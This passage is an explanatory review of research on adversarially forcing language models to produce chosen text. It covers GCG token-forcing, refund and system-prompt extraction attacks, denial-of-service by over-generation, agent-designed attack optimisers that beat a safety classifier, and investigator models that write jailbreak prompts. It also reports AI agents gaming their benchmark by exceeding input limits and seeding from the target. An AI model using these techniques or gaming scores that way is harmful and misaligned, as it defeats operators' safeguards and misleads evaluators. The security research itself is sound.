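Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether every output of a network has an input that produces it. They proved that this is almost always true of whole transformers, the design behind most large language models, if the attacker can choose the input vectors freely.

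The proof for one common building block is short. The block takes a vector *x*, scales it to a standard size, computes a correction *f* from the scaled version and adds the correction to *x*. To get the output *y*, we need

$$x=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

where LN is the scaling. Because of the scaling, the correction can never be larger than some limit *M*. The right-hand side therefore always lies within a distance *M* of *y*, and so it maps the ball of that radius around *y* into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is, and that point is the input we need.

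In a demonstration, the researchers found input vectors that made GPT-2, a language model from 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. But GPT-2 produced all the words at once from vectors the researchers had chosen. A chatbot's user can only send tokens, and the chatbot writes its reply one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorems don't directly cover this case.

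They also proved that the result fails when a transformer feeds its first output vector back in to compute a second. The second vector equals the first plus a limited correction, so no input can make the two differ by more than that limit. This doesn't prove that some sentences are unreachable, because a model chooses tokens by comparing scores and doesn't need exact vectors. But it means the general result gives no reason to expect a prompt for every sentence, and counting shows that short prompts can't reach them all.

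### Controlling a bot within meaningful language

An earlier paper, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), went much further, concluding that a well-trained chatbot is controllable, so a skilled adversary could steer it to any meaningful sentence. The paper counts a sentence as meaningful if it can be built by joining, completing and dividing pieces of text from the internet. It calls a model controllable if, for every such sentence, some starting input almost certainly leads to it within a limited number of steps.

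The conclusion depends mostly on Soatto and colleagues' assumption that every meaningful sentence has at least one input that leads the model to produce it. They note that checking this exhaustively is impossible in practice. Their definition of a well-trained model doesn't imply it either. The definition requires every sentence that the model produces with more than a certain probability to be meaningful. A model that always answers "hello" meets that requirement, even though no input leads it to any other sentence.

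They do prove conditions for controlling the last few tokens of a conversation in which the user and the bot take turns. One sufficient condition is that, when the user changes a single earlier entry and keeps the rest fixed, each possible next entry results from exactly one choice of that earlier entry. Real dialogue models are far from meeting this condition, since huge numbers of messages can lead to the same reply, such as "I don't know".

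Later researchers have been sceptical for similar reasons. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls the assumptions strong and points out that the probabilities involved may be negligible in practice. Bhargava and colleagues object that leaving out meaningless text makes the results hard to apply. Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't predict what a bot does with gibberish. This gap is serious for security because gradient searches often find trigger inputs that make no sense.

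### Eliciting a behaviour instead of a sentence

An attacker who will accept any insult has an easier task than one who wants a particular insult. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out a bad behaviour however rare it was to begin with.

They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved writer, *P*₋, and a well-behaved one, *P*₊. Before any prompt, the bad writer has a small weight α:

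$$P(s)=\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)$$

A prompt shifts the weights in the same way that evidence shifts the odds between two suspects. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the bad writer continues the text are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

So the attacker fills the prompt with sentences that the bad writer would be much more likely to write. Suppose α is one in a million and the bad writer is e⁵ (about 148) times more likely to write each sentence. Three sentences multiply the odds by about 3.3 million, raising the bad writer's weight to 77%.

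The theorem scores each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. Let γ be a negative number that the bad writer's average score never exceeds, and let β be the minimum average gain in the logarithm of the odds per sentence. Some prompt then brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

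Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 and log(1/α) at 18 to 30 for models of the LLaMA family. In the worst case for the attacker, with β = 5, log(1/α) = 30 and ε = 0.1, seven sentences are enough. Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 to log(1/α), which means about 1.4 more sentences when β is 5.

In the same framework, a system prompt that encourages good behaviour means the attacker needs a longer prompt to be guaranteed success, and the added length is roughly proportional to the length of the system prompt. The model's refusals during a conversation also work against the attacker, because they are evidence for the good writer. If the operator generates *n* replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs just log(*n*)/β more sentences.

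### What the theorem assumes

Wolf and colleagues point out that any model can be written as a mixture. The theorem also requires that the bad writer behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and that it remain distinguishable from the good writer however long the text becomes.

Suppose a chatbot ignores its input and insults the user once in a million replies. Insults have a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make them more common. The theorem doesn't apply because this chatbot has no persistently badly behaved part that a prompt could bring out. The claim in the paper's abstract covers any behaviour with a finite probability, but only "within the limits of this framework", and this chatbot falls outside those limits.

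Real language models do adapt to their input, so the assumption is more plausible for them, but it is hard to test because nobody can extract the bad writer from a model. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a model with safety training, on statements that express a disagreeable personality. They then sampled sentences from the copy and put them in prompts for the original. As the prompts grew longer, the original's behaviour moved towards the copy's, and its average score became negative after about three sentences, as the fitted formula predicted. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

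This supports the practical claim that a few sentences can change how a safety-trained model behaves. It is weaker evidence for the mixture, because a model that only imitates its prompt's style would shift in much the same way. The main example was a disagreeable personality, which is milder than a threat. The theorem concerns the average score of the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee that a prompt can produce a particular response.

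Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in the model before safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right prompt.

### Asking compared with searching

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures what ordinary requests can achieve. It tested three small models by asking for stories with a given level of formality from 0 to 1, then telling each model how far off it was and letting it try again. Without examples in the request, no model could cover the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

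These results are compatible with the finding that four tokens can make a very unlikely word the most likely one, because Cheng and colleagues used requests that a person might write, while Bhargava and colleagues searched for any tokens that worked. An attacker may therefore easily manipulate a model that its users find hard to control.

The method also comes with a statistical guarantee that needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Suppose there are *N* possible outcomes, and we want to be sure, with probability 1 − δ, of seeing every outcome that at least a share *p* of requests produces. The number of random requests we need is

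$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With two outcomes, safe and unsafe, δ = 0.05 and *p* = 0.01, this comes to 368 requests. An operator could use such a test to check how a chatbot responds to ordinary users. The test offers little protection against an attacker, because its guarantee covers only requests like those the tester samples, and only outcomes with a probability of at least *p*. If one request in a billion is a trigger input, the chance that a sample of 368 contains one is about one in 2.7 million.

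## Forcing exact text from a safety-trained model: the LLaMA-2 experiments of 2024 and what followed

The control-theory experiments forced only single tokens, from models without safety training. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an optimiser that can often force whole sentences from safety-trained models. In 2024 Geiping and colleagues used GCG to find out how many kinds of reply they could force from LLaMA-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had tuned heavily for safety.

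### How GCG searches

The search needs a number that falls as the target response becomes more probable. Write *x* for the tokens the attacker controls and *y*\* for the target, with *m* tokens. The model also reads fixed text before the attacker's tokens, *a*, such as the system prompt and an ordinary question, and fixed text after them, *b*, usually just the marker that opens the model's turn. The token-forcing loss is

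$$L(x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y^{*}_t\mid a,\,x,\,b,\,y^{*}_1,\dots,y^{*}_{t-1})$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the target. He and Glass minimised nearly the same quantity in 2018, but their models took only the attacker's text as input, so *a* and *b* were empty.

GCG lowers the loss as follows, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used:

1. Start with 20 placeholder tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position. For each position, list the 256 tokens that should lower the loss most according to the gradient.
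3. Make 512 copies of the current input. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the true loss of each.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for 500 rounds.

With LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each round has 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The search uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, then tests a tenth of those on the model. A full search takes 256,000 runs of the model.

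Gibbs-enum, the 2018 search, goes through the input one position at a time and accepts only swaps that lower the loss. GCG compares swaps at all positions in the same round, so it can change whichever position helps most. It also keeps the best of the 512 copies even if all are worse than the current input, so it can move on from an input that no single swap improves.

The first of these changes matters a great deal. Zou and colleagues took 100 strings from a collection of threats, insults, false claims and other harmful text averaging 16 tokens each. GCG made LLaMA-2-7b-chat output 57% of them exactly, and Vicuna-7B, another open chat model, 88%. AutoPrompt, a similar method from 2020 that tries replacements at only one position per round, produced 3% and 25% with the same number of runs. Two methods that adjust vectors smoothly, as He and Glass first tried, produced no exact match on either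 model.

An attacker can also look for one input that works in many conversations by adding up the loss over a batch of different contexts and choosing the swaps that lower the total. Geiping and colleagues used this version when they didn't want to assume a particular system prompt.

### One input, fifty replies

Geiping and colleagues kept LLaMA-2's original system prompt, a long set of safety instructions that Meta later withdrew because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. They ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 rounds, depending on the goal, then sampled 50 replies to each finished input.

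Their attack success rate is the share of the target text that a reply reproduces, averaged over the 50 replies. A score of 40% could mean that 20 replies contained the whole target and 30 contained none of it, or that every reply contained about 40% of it. The first is much worse for an operator when the target is a promise, because a reply that contains only part of the promise may not promise anything.

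A score of 100% means that every reply contained the whole target. If the true success rate were 94%, fifty successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

The researchers also limited which tokens the search could use. Most attacks drew on the 25,420 tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters. Others used only Chinese characters (700 tokens) or only symbols without letters (1,582 tokens).

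### Numbers, refunds and web addresses

The simplest goal was to make the model output a fixed sequence of random digits. A chat model would hardly ever open a reply this way, and the researchers put the normal probability at 0%. With 256 tokens chosen by the attacker, the model gave the sequence every time. Even a 94% success rate on 15 digits, at one token each, requires an average probability of 99.6% per digit. An attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model also succeeded 100% of the time, so the larger size gave no protection.

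Geiping and colleagues had far more possible inputs to choose from than He and Glass, who never forced a random string. There are about 10¹¹²⁸ inputs of 256 keyboard tokens and only 10¹⁵ sequences of 15 digits, so the number of inputs gives no reason to expect failure. When Geiping's team varied both lengths, longer number sequences needed longer inputs. The input may have to grow faster than the target, but the results were too noisy to tell. If it does, the amount of text that a model can read at once limits how much an attacker can force.

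The refund experiment is closer to a business risk. The researchers wrote a system prompt for an imaginary car dealer in Ohio, loosely based on a real incident. It tells the bot that all sales are final, that its answers are legally binding and that it must not give refunds, whatever the complaint. A customer asks for a refund on a $100,000 Honda Civic and adds 64 tokens of gibberish. In every sampled reply, the bot offered a full refund and asked for the customer's bank details. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the score was 41% in the paper's list of refund attacks and 43% in its illustration.

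The successful refund inputs are mostly garbled code, names and words from several languages, but they also contain misspelled scraps of the reply, such as fragments of "offer", "complete" and "bank details". An input built only from English-like words also scored 100%, while one built from symbols without letters, which cannot spell any of these words, scored 9.75%. The attack may therefore work partly by giving the model pieces of the reply to reassemble. This can't fully explain forced text, because symbols alone forced the number sequence every time.

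A third attack targets a user instead of the operator. Someone who can't read Chinese copies a passage of Chinese characters into the chatbot and asks for a translation. The passage is nonsense, and the chatbot replies with a web address the attacker chose. This worked every time, even for an address the researchers describe as completely new to the model. To do harm, the attacker has to get the passage in front of the user, who then has to copy it and click the link.

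The researchers next tried to extract the system prompt, which the model had been instructed never to reveal. They searched for inputs using one set of system prompts and tested them on others. The best input scored 90%, and others scored between 63% and 82%. A version that also instructed an imaginary email function to send the system prompt to the attacker scored 55%. Extracting the system prompt also helps with the refund attack, because an attacker needs it to compute the token-forcing loss for a particular bot.

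Other inputs made the model swear, name a television character as president of the United States (83%), or recite the abstract of the researchers' own paper (62%). Reciting the abstract took an input much longer than the abstract itself. Sixteen tokens were enough to make the model end its reply before writing a word, whatever text came before them. An empty reply is only a nuisance in a chat, but it could stop a program that relies on the model.

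The search fails when the attacker specifies the goal badly. In one test, the researchers asked only for replies that avoided a list of common refusal phrases. The search found inputs that made the model refuse in mock-Shakespearean English, without using any of the listed phrases. GCG also struggled when restricted to very small sets of tokens, such as invisible characters.

### How many sentences an attacker can force

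Geiping and colleagues conclude that free-text input to these models allows "almost any outcome". They tested a wide range of goals but only a few targets for each, so their success rates can't be used to estimate what share of sentences an attacker could force. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, measured that share with 800 targets, 200 each from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and the harmful strings of Zou and colleagues. They gave GCG 20 tokens and 1,000 rounds, and counted a success when the most probable reply contained the exact target.

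| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-13B chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |

On LLaMA-2, the search failed for most of the harmless sentences, in many cases because the target was long. For the 7B model, the success rate was 71% for targets of up to ten tokens and below 10% for those longer than 22. Allowing the attacker 30 input tokens instead of 20 raised the rate from 40% to 67% on Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% on headlines, so many of the targets that failed do have longer trigger inputs. When the target was a random string of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time.

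Harmful strings were the easiest targets on all four models. In 2018, by contrast, gibbs-enum found inputs for most normal replies on Ubuntu but for no malicious ones. Cherepanova and Zou point out that the harmful strings and the Wikipedia sentences were, on average, more predictable to the models than the emails and headlines. Training data from the web contains a lot of abuse, while the 2018 support bot's training data contained very little. Safety training should have made the harmful strings harder to force, but any such effect was too small to outweigh this difference. The researchers didn't attack the same models without safety training, so the comparison can't show whether it had an effect.

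Training a model to forget particular material made it harder to force the model to produce that material. Cherepanova and Zou tried to force 60 facts from the Harry Potter books out of LLaMA-2-7B and out of a copy that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The success rate was 66% on the original and 36% on the copy.

An attacker who wants harmless text could also just ask for it. Cherepanova and Zou compared their gibberish inputs with a plain request to repeat the sentence. On LLaMA-2-7B, the harmful strings had an average log-likelihood of −0.48 per token with the gibberish and −2.5 with the plain request, or typical token probabilities of 62% and 8%. On Vicuna, the plain request mostly did better. Part of the gap on LLaMA-2 may come from its tendency to add words at the start, such as a polite phrase, which makes the exact target less probable.

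The inputs are also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the working inputs, and changing two or more tokens broke over 90%. An attacker must therefore deliver the input intact.

### Why the gibberish works

Geiping and colleagues looked through their successful inputs for patterns and found several that recur.

Many of the adversarial inputs imitate computer code, with commands that would define or replace text in a real program. The researchers suggest that the model then continues the text as if it were a program's output, where its training to be polite has less influence.

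Other inputs seem to blur who is speaking, which the researchers call role hacking. Some contain fragments of the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Others leave a bracket or quotation mark open, and the reply then gives the target text, closes the bracket or quotation mark, and often returns to normal. After swearing, one model wrote "Why are you saying that?", as if the user had written the swear word.

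A third group mixes German, Chinese and Russian words with English ones. People who write jailbreaks by hand had already found that switching languages can get around safety training.

Some tokens, including the Dutch word for "media files", turned up unexpectedly often. Researchers call these glitch tokens. They were common in the text used to build the model's vocabulary, so they were included in it, but they are rare in the text used to train the model, which has had little chance to learn what to do with them. Geiping and colleagues think developers could remove this weakness by checking the vocabulary.

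The researchers counted how often each token appeared, so these patterns are real. Their explanation of why the patterns work is mostly interpretation, and they write that they see no evidence that any of these strategies is necessary. In their best test, which used the attack that repeats system prompts, they removed brackets, dots and programming keywords from the permitted tokens. The attack became less effective but still worked. An input made only of symbols scored 80%, higher than two inputs made from the full keyboard set (69% and 73%), so the attack needs neither foreign words nor programming keywords.

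Cherepanova and Zou found that deleting all the punctuation broke 97% of the inputs for LLaMA-2. This is only weak evidence for the explanations based on code and open brackets, because changing any two tokens already broke over 90% of the inputs, and most of them contain a lot of punctuation.

They also found that inputs for Wikipedia sentences often contained tokens such as "wiki", which never appeared in the targets. These tokens apparently steered the model towards the right kind of text. On average, only about two of an input's 20 tokens came from the target, and inputs that shared more tokens with the target were not significantly more successful. That count covers only whole tokens, so it would miss misspelled fragments of the target like those in the refund inputs.

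### Replies that do not stop

A long reply can be expensive for the operator whatever its content, because the model has to compute every token. Geiping and colleagues made LLaMA-2-7b-chat write extremely long replies by using the greeting "Hello There", repeated 24 times, as the target text. Without an attack, replies averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 had 178. With 64 tokens chosen by the attacker, the average rose 47-fold to 6,019. Once the repetition had taken the model outside the usual form of a chat, it wrote gibberish and failed to produce the token that ends a reply. The researchers note that a stricter limit on reply length would have contained the damage.

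That attack requires the model's gradients. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested two black-box attacks that learn only from the model's replies. They measured severity with the over-generation factor, which is the reply's length divided by the model's context window (the length of text it is designed to handle at once). If the window is 4,096 tokens, a reply of 8,192 tokens has a factor of 2.

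Their first attack evolves short inputs of three to seven English words. It sends a group of inputs to the model, keeps the half with the best scores, and combines and randomly changes them to make the next group. An input scores higher if it draws a long reply, and lower if the input itself is longer or the reply ends early. On Phi-3-mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, the evolved inputs reached an average factor of 1.39, compared with 0.51 for random short inputs.

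The figures Manu and colleagues report don't support their claim that this attack beat every comparison on all three models they tried. On DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the evolved inputs averaged 0.49 and random words averaged 0.50. On LLaMA-2-7B, the evolved inputs averaged 0.47 and random words 0.42. Both are base models without chat training, which often keep generating text after a few random words anyway, so the attack had less to add.

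The second attack uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that writes up to 64 tokens. The researchers trained the network against the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, then also tested it on other models, with 1,000 runs each and replies cut off at 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Average reply, no attack | Average reply, attack | Attacked replies that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (base) | 1,477 tokens | 8,342 tokens | 28.7% |
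| LLaMA-2-13B chat | 369 tokens | 2,055 tokens | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 tokens | 11,061 tokens | 46.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B (base) | 1,671 tokens | 3,113 tokens | 0.3% |

The LLaMA-2 chat model was less affected than the related base model, perhaps because chat training includes many examples of replies that end, although the two models also differ in size. Its replies still became more than five times as long. On Phi-3-mini, the average time for a reply rose from 49 to 220 seconds. The operator pays for that time, and other users may have to wait. Manu and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so their figures can't be assumed to apply to the large models behind today's main chatbots.

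### Search methods written by AI agents

Researchers have published more than 30 variants and rivals of GCG. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to improve on them. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and scores of 33 existing methods. It then repeatedly read the results so far, wrote a new search method, ran it and used the score to decide what to try next. The agent wrote only the method, which searched for the attack inputs.

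The training task was to force ten random tokens with a 15-token input, so that a method couldn't benefit from the target being a likely sentence. The agent developed about 100 versions on three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The researchers then tested the methods on new targets, using these models and two that the agent had not used, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. All methods had the same computing budget. The table gives the average token-forcing loss, where lower is better. "Tuned" means that a standard program had first searched for the method's best settings.

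| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B (unseen) | Llama-3-8B (unseen) | Average of all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.15 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 3.16 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| ADC | 6.63 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Agent's version 53 | 4.17 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Agent's version 82 | 4.49 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

On average, the agent's methods clearly beat the best older one, I-GCG with tuned settings, and the gain is especially large on Llama-3-8B. The size of the scores suggests that they are averages per token. If so, GCG's 3.55 means that each target token typically has a probability of 3%, and version 53's 0.40 means 67%. Even at 67% per token, the chance of producing ten target tokens in a row is only about 2%, so random text remains hard to force with such a short input.

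The gains were uneven. On Gemma-2-2B, the older method ADC, untuned, beat both of the agent's versions. On Llama-2-7B, neither of the agent's versions did better than plain GCG, although the agent had spent 44 of its experiments on that model.

ADC lets each position hold a weighted mix of tokens and gradually narrows the mix to a single token. It descends from the smooth search that produced nothing in 2018 and again in the 2023 comparison, and the agent built version 82 on ADC. The earlier searches therefore failed because of how they converted vectors back to real tokens, and a better conversion method made smooth search competitive.

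Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Claude reached a training loss of 2.12 on Qwen when it started from GCG alone, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection of methods. *Claudini* reports few new ideas, mainly ways to get the search improving again after it stalls.

Agents also found ways to score well without a better method. In another run, Claude lengthened the input beyond the permitted size and reused earlier successful inputs as starting points, which improved its training score but didn't help on new targets. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 began starting the search from the target itself, since a 15-token input has room for the whole ten-token target. The researchers excluded this version because it wasn't a better optimiser, but it is an effective way to force harmless text.

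Models other than LLaMA-2 can also be forced to produce fixed text. The agent's methods also worked on a more realistic task, an attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The attacker had to make the model answer "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best method succeeded on all 50 test instructions, even though the agent had developed it on other models and random targets. The best older method succeeded on 82%. Researchers also set the agent to attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. The target was a fixed output that skips the model's reasoning and declares the message safe. The agent's best method forced this output for 80% of 40 harmful requests, and the best older method for 48%.

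The gradient's contribution is less clear. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens but still ran the model to choose the best. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and ordinary GCG about 25%. In *Claudini*, by contrast, methods without gradients barely lowered the loss. The difference may lie in the tasks. Hofer and colleagues put the attacker's request in the input in plain words and searched only for the tokens around it, so the input already contained most of what the model needed, unlike in *Claudini*, where the targets were random tokens.

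Inputs that GCG finds on an open model mostly fail on closed models from other developers. Hofer and colleagues took inputs that worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the inputs succeeded less than 2% of the time.

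## Models trained to write the prompt for a given response: investigator agents and diffusion models, 2025

GCG needs the target model's gradients, starts a new search for every target response and usually produces gibberish. In 2025 two groups replaced the search with a language model that writes a readable prompt for a given response. The Reverse Dialogue Generator of 2019 was an early, small version of this idea. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*, extended it by training a language model on text in reverse order, so that it predicts what came before a passage. They report that this model found natural-language prompts for specified outputs and outperformed gradient-based methods.

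### An investigator for any string

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call the prompt-writing model an investigator in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. In their string elicitation task, the investigator receives a string *y* and writes a prompt *x*. It succeeds if the target model answers *x* with exactly *y* under greedy decoding. The target was usually Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and the investigator started as a copy of the same model.

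Write *p*_θ(*x*|*y*) for the probability that the investigator writes *x* when given *y*, and *p*ₘ for probabilities under the target model. Training aims to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\big]+\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid y)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_m(x)\big]$$

The first term is the elicitation reward, the log-likelihood of the string given the prompt. The second rewards diversity, because it grows when the investigator spreads its probability over many different prompts. The third penalises prompts to which the target model assigns low probability, which discourages gibberish.

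If both weights are 1, Bayes' rule turns the objective into

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\log p_m(y)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x\mid y)\,\|\,p_m(x\mid y)\big)\Big]$$

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. The best investigator therefore writes each prompt exactly as often as it would precede *y* in the target model's own text. In practice, Li and colleagues used smaller weights, which put more emphasis on the reward.

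The training has three stages:

1. Collect 110,163 opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, and record the target model's reply to each. Swap the pairs and train the investigator to predict the message from the reply.
2. For each target string, let the investigator write several prompts and compute the probability of the string after each. Take pairs of prompts, mark the better one in each pair, and train the investigator to prefer it. Repeat with new prompts.
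3. Go back to the investigator from stage 1 and repeat stage 2, this time penalising prompts that the earlier investigators would write. After several such rounds, pool the investigators.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let *g*(*x*) be the rise in the log-likelihood that the investigator gives to the prompt *x*, compared with its value before the update. For a better prompt *x*ʷ and a worse one *x*ˡ, the loss is

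$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x^{w})-g(x^{l})\,]\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the training holds the investigator to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls when the better prompt gains probability relative to the worse one. Ranking the prompts takes the target's token probabilities but not its gradients, so the attacker's access lies between black-box and white-box.

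The third stage follows the Frank-Wolfe method, which solves a series of simpler problems and averages the answers. Write *Q*ᵢ₋₁(*x*|*y*) for the probability that the pooled investigators from earlier rounds give to a prompt. In round *i* the reward is then

$$r_i(x,y)=\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\log Q_{i-1}(x\mid y)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the string has a log-likelihood of −0.1 given prompt A and −1.5 given prompt B. The earlier investigators assign a log-likelihood of −8 to A and −20 to B. If λ is 0.5, A scores 3.9 and B scores 8.5, so the next investigator learns to write B, although B is less likely to produce the string.

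### Near-perfect scores and what they measured

Li and colleagues tested the investigators on the 574 harmful strings that Zou and colleagues collected, and on 50 requests that a model should refuse. For each target, they sampled 25 prompts and kept the one with the highest log-likelihood. They counted a string as a success only if the model's greedy reply matched it. GPT-4 judged the replies to the requests, and Li and colleagues note that it gives some false positives.

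| Method | Exact harmful strings | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (on Llama 2) | 57.0% | 56% |
| Adaptive Attacks (hand-designed prompts, adjusted to the model) | not tested | 100% |
| Investigator, swapped pairs only | 2.6% | 42% |
| Investigator after DPO | 98.8% | 100% |
| Investigators from all rounds, pooled | 97.7% | 98% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 98% for the DPO investigator on requests, a difference of one request in 50.

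The comparison with GCG is weak. Zou and colleagues attacked a different model with a different selection of strings, and Li and colleagues say the figures are not directly comparable. GCG was also limited to 20 tokens, while the investigator could write up to 128, enough to include the whole target.

The training strings were also close to the test strings, because Li and colleagues made 5,000 of them by showing Llama examples from the test set and asking for more. The 98.8% figure therefore applies to an attacker who knows roughly which replies to force, and may not carry over to unrelated text. Such an attacker needs only modest equipment, since every experiment ran on one machine with eight GPUs and an investigator with one billion parameters forced 100% of the strings.

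The prompts worked much less well on other companies' models. They made the larger Llama-3.3 70B produce 75.8% of the strings, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two closed models from 2024, produced only 9% to 12%. On the harmful requests, the prompts succeeded up to 28% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude. When Li and colleagues replaced the real ChatGPT conversations in stage 1 with machine-written ones, these rates fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude. The real conversations may include jailbreaks written by people, which may explain much of the success against closed models.

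Li and colleagues also targeted behaviours described in words instead of exact strings. One model wrote a response that fitted the description, and a second wrote a prompt for that response. For hallucinations, they took 3,600 targets from a test of common misconceptions and counted a success if any of 25 prompts drew a reply that a language model judged to support the false belief. They succeeded on 85.2% of the targets. The investigator trained only on swapped pairs had already reached 81.7%, so the later stages, which were essential for exact strings, added only 3.5 percentage points.

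Some successes are also more serious than others. In one, the model answered a question about bullfighting by saying that the cape's colour helps to provoke the bull, which could mislead a reader. In another, the prompt was a first-person story about a vampire bite, and the model just continued it.

### "Repeat after me"

Preference training often collapsed into one trick, in which the investigator copied the string into the prompt and asked the model to repeat it. Li and colleagues treat this as a loss of diversity, but it is also close to the best solution of the objective when the reward has a large weight. If diversity and fluency have the same weight β, the best investigator writes prompts in proportion to

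$$p_m(x)\,p_m(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose an ordinary question has a probability of 10⁻⁶ as text and produces the target string 0.1% of the time, while a request to repeat the string has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and produces it 90% of the time. With β = 1, multiplying the two probabilities for each prompt gives nearly equal results, and the investigator writes the repetition request 47% of the time. With β = 0.5, it writes that request 99.9% of the time.

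The later rounds only partly solved this. On the harmful strings, the pooled investigators scored far higher on diversity than the DPO investigator (3.416 against 0.107). Yet the printed prompts from all four rounds quote the whole string and tell the model to answer with it, so the penalty mostly produced new wordings of the same request.

The rounds did produce other strategies when the target was ordinary web text and the model was a base model, without chat training. For a passage about the red panda, the DPO investigator copied most of the passage into its prompt. Later investigators instead wrote a fact sheet about the animal or the opening of a news report on it.

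A model that follows instructions will write most harmless text on request, so an attacker gains very little by making it do so. Forcing a reply matters for security only if the reply is forbidden, reaches someone other than the attacker, or triggers an action. Each of the following hypothetical cases meets one of these conditions.

Suppose a man gets a bank's chatbot to write a threat that its developers trained it never to write. He typed the threat himself and only he reads it, so he gains nothing and frightens nobody, though the bank learns that the safety training can fail. That failure becomes dangerous when the forced text is only the opening of a reply and the model goes on to give instructions the man did not have. The 50 harmful requests are therefore a better test of danger than the 574 strings.

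A hotel owner could post a review of a rival hotel containing text that makes a travel chatbot tell customers "this hotel closed in May". No developer would train a model to refuse to say that, because the chatbot should say it when it is true. But when it is false, it misleads customers who had no part in the attack, and they book elsewhere.

If a shop's software pays a refund whenever the chatbot's reply contains a certain code, a customer who has seen the code can get a refund by asking the chatbot to repeat it. The shop loses money even though the text is harmless and only the customer reads it. The attack requires nothing more than this request, and the fault is in the shop's software, which lets a string of text authorise a payment.

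Attackers can also train models to write prompts for this last kind of target. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections against agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a user. The reward depends on how the agent responds to the finished injection, so the attacker does not need to specify the wording of any reply.

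### Filling in a missing prompt

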